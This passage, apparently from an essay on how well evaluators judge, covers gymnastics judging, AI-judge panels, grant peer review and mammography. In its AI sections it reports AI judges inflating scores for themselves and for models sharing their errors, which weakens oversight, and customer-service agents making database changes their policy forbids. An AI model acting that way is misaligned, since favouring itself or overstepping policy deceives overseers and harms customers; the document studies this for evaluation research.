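| Aerobic | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Rhythmic | 0.34 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Acrobatic | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Trampoline | −0.05 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |

For the best men, the bonus is between 0.06 and 0.15 points. It has the same form as the physicist's bonus for physics proposals, and it can distort a close ranking as much. If two men's routines deserve 9.0 and 9.1, a neutral judge would rank them correctly about 68% of the time, but a judge who gives the weaker man the average finalist's bonus would do so only half the time.

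Judges did not significantly mark down their compatriots' closest rivals in any discipline. Individual judges differed widely, and some gave compatriots a bonus two or three times the usual error. National averages hide these differences. South Korea had a high average bonus and the Netherlands a slightly negative one, but both had good and bad judges.

The FIG rarely has judges mark gymnasts from their own country in single-apparatus finals, where this happened in only 4 of 740 performances. Avoiding such pairings is harder in all-around finals, which need many judges. When Heiniger and Mercier removed the marks that judges gave compatriots in all-around finals, the ranking changed in 42% of the finals, but only one podium changed. The 42% probably overstates the effect of favouritism, because removing an unbiased judge's mark can also change a close ranking.

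### Six apparatus or four

Mercier and Heiniger did not compare judges by the apparatus they had competed on, so their records cannot show whether a former pommel horse specialist judges pommel horse better than other ex-gymnasts do. They cite a 2012 study by Pizzera, which concluded that judges benefit from their physical experience of gymnastics. They also cite research in which novices missed faults because they looked down at their scoring sheets more often than experienced international judges did.

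Mercier and Heiniger found that women's evaluations in artistic gymnastics were about 15% more accurate than men's, which may bear on breadth. Male judges cover six apparatus and receive less training, while female judges cover four. The gap would be expected if breadth reduces accuracy, but men also judge longer routines, with ten elements instead of eight. Trampoline is a partial check, because its male and female judges have the same training and judge the same events. Women were more accurate there too, by a smaller margin, so breadth cannot be the whole explanation. Mercier and Heiniger suspect that the larger number of female gymnasts gives the sport more good female judges to choose from.

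### How much averaging helps

Panels exist partly because one judge's slip matters less in an average. How much less depends on whether the judges slip together. Let each of n judges have error variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of their average contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

variance of the panel mean = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

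Adding judges shrinks only the second term. With ρ at 0.5, a panel of nine judges has 0.5 + 0.5/9, or 56%, of a single judge's error variance.

| Error correlation | Variance left with 3 judges | With 9 judges | With unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 29% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 56% | 50% |

Another way to express this is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise:

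effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.8 independent judges. Adding more such judges can't reduce the error variance of the panel's average below half that of a single member. A funder who can find a specialist with half a panel member's error variance therefore doesn't need the panel.

The gymnastics records can't be used to estimate ρ, because subtracting the panel's median removes most of the error that the judges share. If the whole panel shared half of each judge's error variance, the distances from the median would be only about 70% as large as the judges' true errors. Estimating ρ requires gold labels from outside the panel.

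### Panels of AI models

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing a single large AI judge with a panel of several smaller ones from different companies. They compared GPT-4 with a panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's kappa with human graders was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, against 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

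The panel had a smaller advantage over its own members. Haiku alone reached kappas of 0.75, 0.89 and 0.87. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to overthink, its lowest kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel more clearly reduced bias. On one collection, each model that also served as a judge received its most inflated score from itself, and pooling verdicts from different model families reduced this favouritism.

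A panel dilutes one judge's bias when the other judges don't share it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

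A judge with the same misconception as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that all nine judges tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

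*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-votes formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label was the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 effective votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the error correlation to 0.46.

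Some items are hard for everyone, which makes errors coincide even if judges share no misconception. When Kohli simulated judges who were independent apart from the effect of item difficulty, they still reached about 94%. Kohli also estimated that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which implies correlations of only 0.08 to 0.16. That comparison favors people because the gold label is their own majority opinion, so a mistake that most of them share counts as the right answer, as it does with a gymnastics panel's median.

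Adding more models barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same kinds of item and again found about two effective votes. They also measured how closely the models' votes matched the spread of human opinion, for example 60% for one answer, 30% for another and 10% for the third. The panel matched it as well as 2.3 to 3.7 randomly chosen people would, and they project that doubling the panel to 64 models would raise that number by about 0.1 at most.

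Choosing different members worked better than adding more. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels made more varied errors and were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so some of the accuracy gain may be luck.

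### Accurate judges with shared errors

Independence is useful only if the judges are good enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open models with frontier models, the most capable available, on 400 pairs from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
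| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models from different companies had half as many effective votes as the small models but gave far better verdicts. The mixed panel had the most effective votes but gave worse verdicts than the three frontier models. The formula for effective votes measures independence relative to one member's error and does not measure how large that error is. On a second collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best, scoring 71% against 68% for the three frontier models.

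The correlation of 0.56 may come partly from errors in the answer key. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to make the same error, which raises the correlation most for judges with few errors of their own. If 3% of labels were wrong and each judge truly and independently erred on 5% of pairs, their measured errors would still have a correlation of about 0.33. For judges as weak as the small open models, the same 3% would add almost nothing. Rechecking the pairs that all the frontier models "got wrong" would show how many are real shared mistakes.

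Ignoring shared errors can also make weak evidence look conclusive. When ten judges compare two systems on 100 items, their 1,000 votes are not independent observations. In one set of resampled comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found that treating every vote as independent produced a significant difference in 28% of cases where counting each item once did not.

### Four evaluators and 2,160 AI-agent episodes

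Evaluators can also disagree because they look at different evidence. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses 2,160 recorded episodes in which an AI agent served a simulated airline or shop customer and could change records in a database. The tasks come from tau2-bench, a public test with written company policies. In a typical failure, a customer asks to cancel a booking, and the agent politely cancels it even though the policy doesn't allow anyone to do so.

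Four evaluators scored every episode. The first was the benchmark's own scoring, which compared the final database and the agent's actions with a stored answer. The second and third were versions of a general-purpose judge, GPT-4.1-mini. One read the conversation and the tool calls, and the other also read the policy. The fourth was a simple rule that checked whether the agent had changed the database and whether the task called for a change.

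The judge without the policy gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes, but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2%. It passed 96% of all episodes, including 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark failed. At those pass rates, chance agreement is 53%, so kappa is about 0.07, and the judge's verdicts gave almost no information about which episodes the benchmark would fail.

Im and a colleague then labelled 120 episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, and 55 that were entirely correct. Im also tested stronger judges on these episodes, this time giving them the full conversations.

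| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy seems to have made GPT-5.6 Sol more severe without making it more discriminating. In all, the two people found 53 episodes with a wrong decision about changing the database. Sol failed 34 of these without the policy and 51 with it. A standard way to separate severity from discrimination is

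discrimination = Φ⁻¹(share of wrong episodes failed) − Φ⁻¹(share of correct episodes failed)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The result is 1.2 both times.

The simple rule was bound to catch all 11 forbidden changes, because Im counted an episode among them only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, which is what the rule detects. The rule also needs someone to specify beforehand whether each task calls for a change. It missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions, mostly because the agent made a change when one was due but got its content or timing wrong. Still, with that one fact about each task, the rule caught failures that the judge missed because the conversation was fluent.

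### When to send a disagreement to a specialist

When a panel's marks differ widely, FIG officials already review the routine on video after the competition. The usual errors in the first table suggest how large a difference should prompt a review. A mark 0.3 from the median is ordinary for a routine worth 7.0, but for one worth 9.5 it is more than three times the usual error.

Disagreement among AI judges also helps identify the verdicts that are more likely to be wrong. In Kohli's test, the panel was right on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine models agreed, but on only 63.1% of the 681 where they split. If a specialist were right 95% of the time on both groups, referring a split item would raise the chance of a correct verdict by 32 percentage points, and referring a unanimous one would raise it by 4. The split items contained about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but they made up two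 thirds of all items, so a developer with few specialists would have to start with the closest votes.

Not every split needs a specialist, because the scoring model includes other causes of disagreement. Repeating the verdicts helps with noise, and adjusting the scale helps when judges differ in leniency. When information is missing, the judges need a better record. In one of Im's episodes, an AI checker repeatedly rejected a legitimate change to an order because its shortened copy of the record left out the order's status. The standard can also be unclear. Im and the second annotator read the same policy, met to agree on criteria and still reached a kappa of only 0.31 on whether agents had complied with it. A specialist could help there by clarifying the rule, but a third opinion under the same wording might just add to the disagreement. The best cases to refer are those in which judges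 with the same evidence and standard disagree about a fact that a specialist would know.

The second judge must also be able to disagree with the first for a good reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and reports only small gains from cascades, which pass some cases from one judge to another. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Asking the same judge twice is an even weaker check. Im's judge contradicted itself in about 2% of episodes, but it passed all 11 forbidden changes in the original run.

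Rules based on disagreement cannot find errors that the whole panel shares, so some unanimous verdicts need checking as well. In Kohli's test, a specialist who read 50 random unanimous items would expect to find four or five mistakes. Such mistakes may follow a pattern. On the items that all nine models got wrong, about half of the errors were verdicts of "contradiction" where most people saw none. A developer who found this pattern could send unanimous "contradiction" verdicts to a specialist and check fewer of the others.

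## Specialist and outside reviewers in research funding

Referring a case to a specialist helps only if the specialist judges it better, and several teams have tested whether this is true in research funding. Funders receive far more proposals than they can pay for, so they ask working scientists to score them. A proposal on diabetes might go to a diabetes researcher, who knows the methods and the competing projects but may want more funding for the field. It might also go to an outside reviewer, such as a neuroscientist, who has less to gain but may miss a flaw in the plan. This reviewer is close to a generalist but has full scientific training.

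### Separating bias from expertise at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, awards most of its grants on the advice of committees of scientists. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that these reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of their expertise are at least as large as the harm from their bias. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, an earlier draft whose figures may differ from the published ones, explains the method in detail.

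The draft covers 93,558 applications for the R01, the NIH's main research grant, which is worth about $1.7 million over three to five years. The average meeting had about 30 reviewers, and up to three of them scored each application beforehand. The committee dropped the weakest third to half without discussion, and all the members then discussed and voted on the rest. The NIH funded applications almost entirely in order of their final scores.

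Li counts a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Quality is harder to measure, because a rejected project may never produce results. But R01 applicants need such strong preliminary results that they often publish the work whether or not they win the grant. For each application, Li therefore looked for papers by the same applicant on the same topic that came out within a year of the review, too early for the grant to have paid for them, and counted their later citations. She also checked whether winning a grant raised this measure. Some NIH institutes have more money than others, so one application can be funded while another with the same score is rejected. The funded applications were no better cited than the rejected ones with the same score.

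A simplified version of her model is

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × (closeness × quality)

The term c is bias, the extra chance of funding that close applicants get regardless of their quality. The term d is expertise, the additional effect of quality on funding when a close reviewer is involved. In the scoring model, c would correspond to leniency towards one's own field and d to a steeper slope.

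An invented example shows why a funder could gain from a biased specialist. Suppose that an average application has a 20% chance of funding without a close reviewer and 22% with one, and that each standard deviation of quality adds 4 points in the first case and 6 in the second. An application one standard deviation above average then has a 24% chance without a close reviewer and 28% with one. An application one standard deviation below average has a 16% chance either way, because the reviewer's favouritism offsets their greater sensitivity to quality.

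Comparing funding rates alone would not separate bias from information, because good information can raise a field's success rate without any bias. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a committee discounts reviewers' estimates for their noise and funds only applications it expects to be at least one standard deviation above average. It will fund 13% of applications if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 8% if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, since few applications then look certain enough to clear the bar. Li therefore also accounts for how high the bar was.

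Another difficulty is that reviewers tend to cite good scientists. To address this, Li used the difference between permanent committee members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, whom the NIH calls in as needed. Permanent members have more influence, partly because they typically make the first assessment of eight to ten applications per meeting, compared with one or two for temporary members. The two groups are very similar as scientists, and many people serve in both roles at different times. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among those reviewers.

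In the raw data, an applicant's chance of funding is 3.3 percentage points higher for each close permanent member, compared with an average chance of 21.4%. This difference falls to 1.5 points after adjusting for the applicant's record, and to about 0.7 points, or 3.1% of the average chance, when the total number of close reviewers is also held constant. Most of the apparent favouritism was therefore a difference between applicants. The remaining advantage is about the same as that from a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality.

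The link between quality and funding was over 50% stronger for applicants close to at least one permanent member. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?*, adapted from the published paper, has the same pattern, with a steeper line for applicants whom reviewers had cited. Li calculated that the quality of NIH-supported research would fall by 2% to 3% if committees treated applicants close to permanent members like everyone else, which would remove both the bias and the expertise.

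This net gain is small, and it depends on citations being a fair measure. If scientists cite famous colleagues for their fame, a committee's favouritism towards famous applicants will look justified, and Li acknowledges that her method would then underestimate bias. The NIH also destroys individual scores after each meeting, so she could study only the committee's decision. Her results therefore show what happens when a close reviewer has more influence over colleagues, which may differ from how that reviewer would score a proposal alone.

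### Random assignment at a medical school

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) avoided both problems by running the review themselves. They worked with a US medical school that invited ideas for research on diseases of the endocrine (hormone) system and received 150 proposals of about six pages each. The evaluators were 142 senior and junior researchers at the school, with an average of 101 publications. Some had published on these diseases, some had only co-authored with someone who had, and some had no connection with the subject.

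Each evaluator scored the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, which gave 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured the distance between an evaluator and a proposal by how little these keywords overlapped with those of the evaluator's own papers.

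Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Those who had never published on endocrine disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. From the closest pairing of evaluator and proposal to the most distant, scores rose by 0.86 points after adjusting for each evaluator's general leniency and each proposal's general appeal. This estimate has a wide margin of error, with a range of about 0.2 to 1.5 points. After the same adjustments, scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

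Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so better proposals could not have gone systematically to distant evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues also found no sign that evaluators marked down competitors out of self-interest. Self-interest would be expected to produce especially low scores for the very closest proposals, or for close proposals with new ideas, but scores changed smoothly with distance and neither pattern appeared. Seniority and gender made no significant difference. When the researchers let the effect vary between evaluators, it averaged 1.48 points with a standard deviation of 0.61, which implies that about 99% of evaluators were harsher on work close to their own.

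Boudreau and colleagues conclude that specialists notice more. A proposal's merits are often clear from the first page, but its faults may be in details, such as a dosage or a control group, that only a specialist would question. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not record which faults the evaluators found.

The experiment provides less evidence on whether specialists are better at telling good proposals from bad ones. The spread of scores did not change with distance, which seems to count against the idea that specialists are less noisy. But a specialist whose scores rise more steeply with quality would also spread good and bad proposals further apart, and this could hide a reduction in noise. Boudreau and colleagues also compared the ranking from all the evaluators with one based only on each proposal's closest evaluator. The average proposal moved 31.8 places.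 This is a large change, since two random rankings of 150 items would differ by 50 places on average, but part of it must come from replacing about 14 opinions with one. The repeat tests showed that grant reviewers often change even their own scores within two weeks. Correcting the specialists' scores for personal leniency and distance made the two rankings differ more among the best proposals. The researchers think this is because specialists see subtle differences there, but they had no measure of true quality to confirm it.

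Very novel proposals also received lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The estimated score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel, mostly because of the most novel fifth. Among less novel proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score. This result is weaker than the one for distance because nobody can assign novelty at random. Also, without controls for the topic, the author's record and the proposal's format, the drop is only 0.25 points and could be due to chance. The penalty did not depend on distance, so there is no sign that outside reviewers are more open to new ideas than specialists.

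Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, looked for the same harshness in ordinary reviews. They analyzed 1,450 evaluations of 725 biomedical applications, in which the reviewers knew who the applicants were and rated their own expertise. Reviewers who rated themselves as more expert were again harsher. The seniority of the reviewer and of the applicant could alter this pattern, which may reflect social ties.

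### Predictions at the Novo Nordisk Foundation

*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) uses individual reviewers' scores and later results for the same proposals. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, provided 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals from 2012 to 2018. Only 72 reviewers wrote all the evaluations, and each scored proposals independently before a committee met to decide.

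Franzoni and colleagues measured expertise by using a language model to compare each proposal with the reviewer's earlier publications. They counted the closest quarter of proposal-reviewer pairs as expert evaluations. In their example, an endocrinologist is a specialist on a trial for obese patients with pre-diabetes, only just a specialist on gut bacteria and metabolism, and an outsider on the brain activity of neurological patients. Their main analysis compares each reviewer's evaluations of proposals close to and distant from the reviewer's own work, so differences in how severe or lenient reviewers are in general cannot produce the result.

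The scores are in fifths, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The next table covers only funded proposals. The citation figures are rough typical values, converted from averages of logarithms.

| Score | Specialists' evaluations | Typical citations | Other evaluations | Typical citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 413 | 29 | 823 | 43 |
| 2 | 195 | 15 | 639 | 51 |
| 3 | 60 | 18 | 132 | 56 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 97 | 35 |
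| 5 (worst) | 6 | 4 | 122 | 53 |

Projects generally receive fewer citations when specialists give them worse scores, but other reviewers' scores have no clear relation to citations. This pattern holds after controlling for the type and size of the grant, among other things. When a specialist's score was one step worse, the project had about 46% fewer citations. (Franzoni and colleagues give 63%, because they read a change in the logarithm as a percentage.) For other reviewers, the drop was about 8%, which could easily be chance. Publications and mentions in the press and social media followed the same pattern.

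Whether only specialists' scores predict success depends on how much expertise makes a reviewer a specialist. Franzoni and colleagues also divided the evaluations into four equal groups by expertise. By the same conversion, one step on the scale was associated with no difference in citations in the least expert group, 26% fewer in the second, 20% fewer in the third and 51% fewer in the most expert. So reviewers with moderate expertise also had some ability to predict citations.

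### Better predictions with larger errors

Despite this, the specialists' scores were further from the outcomes. Franzoni and colleagues sorted the funded projects into fifths by their results and defined a reviewer's error as

error = |fifth for actual results − fifth for the reviewer's score|

For citations, specialists' scores were off by 1.92 steps on average and other reviewers' by 1.65. These findings can both be true because prediction depends on the order of the scores, while error also depends on their level. An invented example has five projects, one in each fifth.

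| Actual fifth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Outside reviewer's score | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 |

The specialist rates four of the five projects too highly but never ranks a worse project above a better one. The outside reviewer has a smaller average error but doesn't help the funder choose between the projects. A funder could correct for the specialist's generosity, as with any lenient judge.

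In the foundation's data, the specialists' errors were larger when their scores were favourable. The last column below shows the error expected if scores were unrelated to outcomes.

| Score | Specialists' error on citations | Others' error on citations | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 2.20 | 1.97 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.4 |
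| 5 (worst) | 0.83 | 2.10 | 2.0 |

A reviewer who gives the best score can only err by overrating the project, so Franzoni and colleagues conclude that specialists tend to promote weak proposals in their own field. They suggest that specialists may overestimate how much their field matters, like proposals that confirm what they believe, or deliberately steer money to their field. A preference for risky, novel projects is a less likely reason, because specialists did not generally favour novel proposals.

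However, the size of these errors partly reflects how they are measured. The reviewers' scores rank a proposal among all applicants, while its results are ranked only among the funded proposals, which were about 17% of the total. Even a perfect judge who gave the best score to exactly the funded proposals would have an average error of 2, because the results of those proposals would still be spread across all five fifths. An error of about 2 on the best score is therefore not evidence of poor judgement. The gap between specialists and other reviewers is more informative. With other influences held constant, it is about a quarter of a step on citations for the best score and zero for the second best.

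The evidence on low scores is much weaker. Specialists gave one of the two worst scores 1,466 times, but the foundation funded the proposal in only 14 of those cases. Nobody knows how the other proposals would have turned out. The 14 are also unusual, since the foundation funded them despite a specialist's objection. The study therefore provides too little evidence to conclude that specialists are accurate when they reject a proposal.

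Franzoni and colleagues allowed for the missing outcomes by first estimating each proposal's chance of funding, then using it to correct the relation between scores and results. The correction requires a variable that affects funding but is unrelated to a project's quality. They chose the reviewer's workload that month, which ranged from 1 to 189 proposals, arguing that reviewers do not control it and that a heavy load makes decisions less careful. The correction would be inaccurate if proposals in busy months were better or worse than usual. Ordinary regressions without the correction gave similar results.

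### Why specialists are lenient in one study and harsh in another

Specialists favoured work in their own field at the NIH and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, where their average score was 2.85, against 3.01 for other reviewers. In the other two studies, they were harsher on work in their own field. The studies differ in several ways that could explain these conflicting results.

| Study | Sign of closeness | Applicant known | Verdict | Specialists |
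|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Reviewer had cited the applicant | Yes | Committee decision | Lenient |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Shared keywords | No | Individual score | Harsh |
| Gallo and colleagues | Reviewer's own estimate | Yes | Individual score | Harsh |
| Franzoni and colleagues | Similar text | Yes | Individual score before a committee meeting | Lenient |

The studies measure closeness differently. Li's NIH study counts reviewers as close if they have cited the applicant, which usually means they found the applicant's work useful. The medical school study uses keywords, which also count rivals as close, including those whose work the reviewer thinks is wrong. A diabetes researcher who has read a competitor's papers for years without citing any would count as close at the medical school but not at the NIH. Li's result therefore applies to reviewers who probably already respected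 the applicant.

Specialists on a committee can also try to persuade its other members. At the NIH, a permanent member may present an application and argue for it before some thirty colleagues, most of whom know less about it. Evaluators at the medical school only submitted scores and had no way to persuade anyone. Boudreau and colleagues mention the NIH's open discussion and visible names as possible reasons for the difference.

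Visible names cannot fully explain the leniency of reviewers towards their own field, because Gallo and colleagues found harshness where reviewers knew who the applicants were. The panel discussion cannot fully explain it either, because reviewers at the Novo Nordisk Foundation scored applications before it began. They did know, however, that they would soon have to defend their scores to colleagues. In *Meetings that matter*, Oxley (2025) found that expecting a panel discussion can make reviewers assess applications more systematically beforehand. Whether it also makes them more lenient towards their own field is unknown.

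Better proposals are unlikely to explain the specialists' leniency at the foundation, although its staff chose the reviewers and could have sent specialists the stronger proposals. The funded projects that specialists had reviewed were later cited less than the rest, even relative to the average for their field and year, though they also tended to be smaller.

I don't expect specialists to be biased in the same direction everywhere. Their knowledge probably makes them harsher, because it exposes faults, while respect for the applicant or a stake in the field makes them kinder. The review procedure affects which influence is stronger, but no study has changed the features of the procedure one at a time. A funder could do so by having the same specialists score the same proposals with and without applicants' names, and with and without a meeting afterwards.

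Based on the medical school's figures, a proposal whose reviewers are at the 10th percentile of distance would score about 0.6 points lower than an equally good one whose reviewers are at the 80th percentile. A funder can avoid this difference by choosing reviewers at similar distances for every proposal, or by estimating the effect and subtracting it, as Boudreau and colleagues suggest.

### Citations as gold labels

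Both studies that measured how well specialists recognise good work used citations as their main measure of quality. The people who cite a diabetes paper are mostly diabetes researchers, with much the same training and tastes as the specialist who reviewed the proposal. If the whole field overrates a fashionable method, the specialist's high score for it will look like a good prediction. The Novo Nordisk Foundation study also measured public attention, which provides a partial check. Specialists predicted that better too, but press coverage may follow the same fashions.

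Outcomes after rejection are easier to observe in academic promotion, because rejected candidates keep publishing. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, studied Italy's national system for qualifying professors, which selects five-member committees by lottery. Replacing an average member with one whose publication record was one standard deviation stronger lowered a candidate's chance of qualifying by 1.5 percentage points, from an average of 37%. Candidates who qualified under committees with stronger publication records went on to earn more citations than those who qualified under other committees, and the candidates these committees rejected earned fewer. This suggests the committees were better at telling candidates apart as well as stricter, since strictness alone would have made their rejected candidates better than those rejected elsewhere.

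All members of such a committee are professors in the discipline, so this compares stronger with weaker researchers, not specialists with outsiders. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding, but their scores predicted results no better than their colleagues' scores did. A strong research record may help reviewers more in judging careers than in judging projects outside their own field.

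*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviewed 52 experiments on peer review and concluded that a verdict depends mainly on the reviewer's identity and expertise. Reviewers were more reliable at screening out unacceptable work than at ranking the better submissions, but a funder with little money has to choose among the better ones. The experiments seldom show which reviewers were right, because they do not measure true quality.

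A newer trial addresses the lack of random assignment in the Novo Nordisk data. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) is the registered plan for the trial. The researchers planned to recruit biomedical scientists for whom there was at least one proposal close to their own work and one further from it, and to randomly assign which they reviewed. The scientists predict the project's impact, and the researchers compare the predictions with actual publications, citations, media and policy mentions, clinical collaborations and inventions. The plan calls for at least 490 evaluations, and *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) gave mid-March 2026 as the end of the trial. Because every participant must be at least minimally competent to judge the proposal, the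 trial can show whether close specialists predict better than more distant ones in the same broad field, but it does not test reviewers from outside that field.

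## Specialist and general readers in medical diagnosis

Citations are a weak standard for checking evaluators' judgments because most of them come from the specialist's own field. Radiologists' readings of mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, can be checked against a better standard, since doctors can often find out later which women had cancer. Diagnosis also includes cases of every difficulty, from harmless moles to advanced tumours, so researchers can see where specialists do better than general practitioners.

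### Cancers found and women recalled

A radiologist who reads screening mammograms either clears a woman or recalls her for more tests. A radiologist can find more cancers by recalling more women, so a high detection rate may only reflect a low threshold for recall. Radiologists show better discrimination if they find more cancers without recalling more healthy women, or recall fewer healthy women without missing more cancers.

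*Performance parameters for screening and diagnostic mammography* (Sickles, Wolverton and Dee, 2002) compared breast-imaging specialists with general radiologists on a large series of consecutive mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *Multiple-reading protocol bolsters interpretation for non-mammographers*, the specialists had a better record of detecting cancers, and multiple readings can improve the general radiologists' results.

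AuntMinnie's *Breast imagers have the edge but general rads hold their own* reports both recalls and cancers for another comparison. The diagnostic examinations in the table are for women who already have a symptom or a suspicious finding.

| Per 1,000 examinations | Specialists | General radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: women recalled | 65 | 67 |
| Screening: cancers found | 2.5 | 2.0 |
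| Diagnostic: biopsies recommended | 84 | 85 |
| Diagnostic: cancers found | 20 | 16 |

The two groups recalled almost the same share of women, so a lower threshold for recall cannot explain why the specialists found more cancers. Chance might explain it, because cancers are rare in screening. If the true detection rates were 2.5 and 2.0 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, a study would need about 140,000 mammograms in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

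The patients may also have differed. A detection rate is the share of women who have cancer multiplied by the share of those cancers that the radiologist finds. If cancer was 25% more common among the specialists' patients, equally skilled radiologists would produce the same detection rates of 2.5 and 2.0. This possibility also makes it harder to interpret a larger American comparison reported by Physician's Weekly, in which breast imagers were more likely than general radiologists to meet standards for cancer detection and for the share of recalled women who have cancer. Both measures rise when cancer is more common among a radiologist's patients.

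Giving everyone the same mammograms removes this problem. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, about 30 of which came from women with cancer. The 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms found 85% of the cancers, and the other seven found 84%. But the routine readers raised a false alarm on 34% of the healthy women, and the others on 44%. On the bell-curve measure, which separates discrimination from severity, the routine readers score about 1.4 for discrimination and the others about 1.2. With only seven people in the smaller group, one or two poor readers could account for much of the gap.

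Radiologists can also differ mostly in their threshold for referral. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* covers 106,093 screening examinations in a programme where radiologists reading alone would have referred only 1.24% of women. Individual radiologists found between 52% and 75% of the cancers, and those who referred more women tended to find more (a correlation of 0.75). Experience was almost unrelated to the cancer detection rate (a correlation of 0.06), but the reported significance level implies that there were only about eight radiologists, too few to rule out a strong relationship.

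Reading many mammograms may make radiologists stricter about which ones they flag as abnormal. Contemporary OB/GYN's *More screening lowers false positive mammography rate* describes a study of 120 American radiologists and 783,965 mammograms. Higher screening volume and a greater focus on screening were associated with fewer false positives but also with lower cancer detection rates, which is the pattern a stricter threshold would produce.

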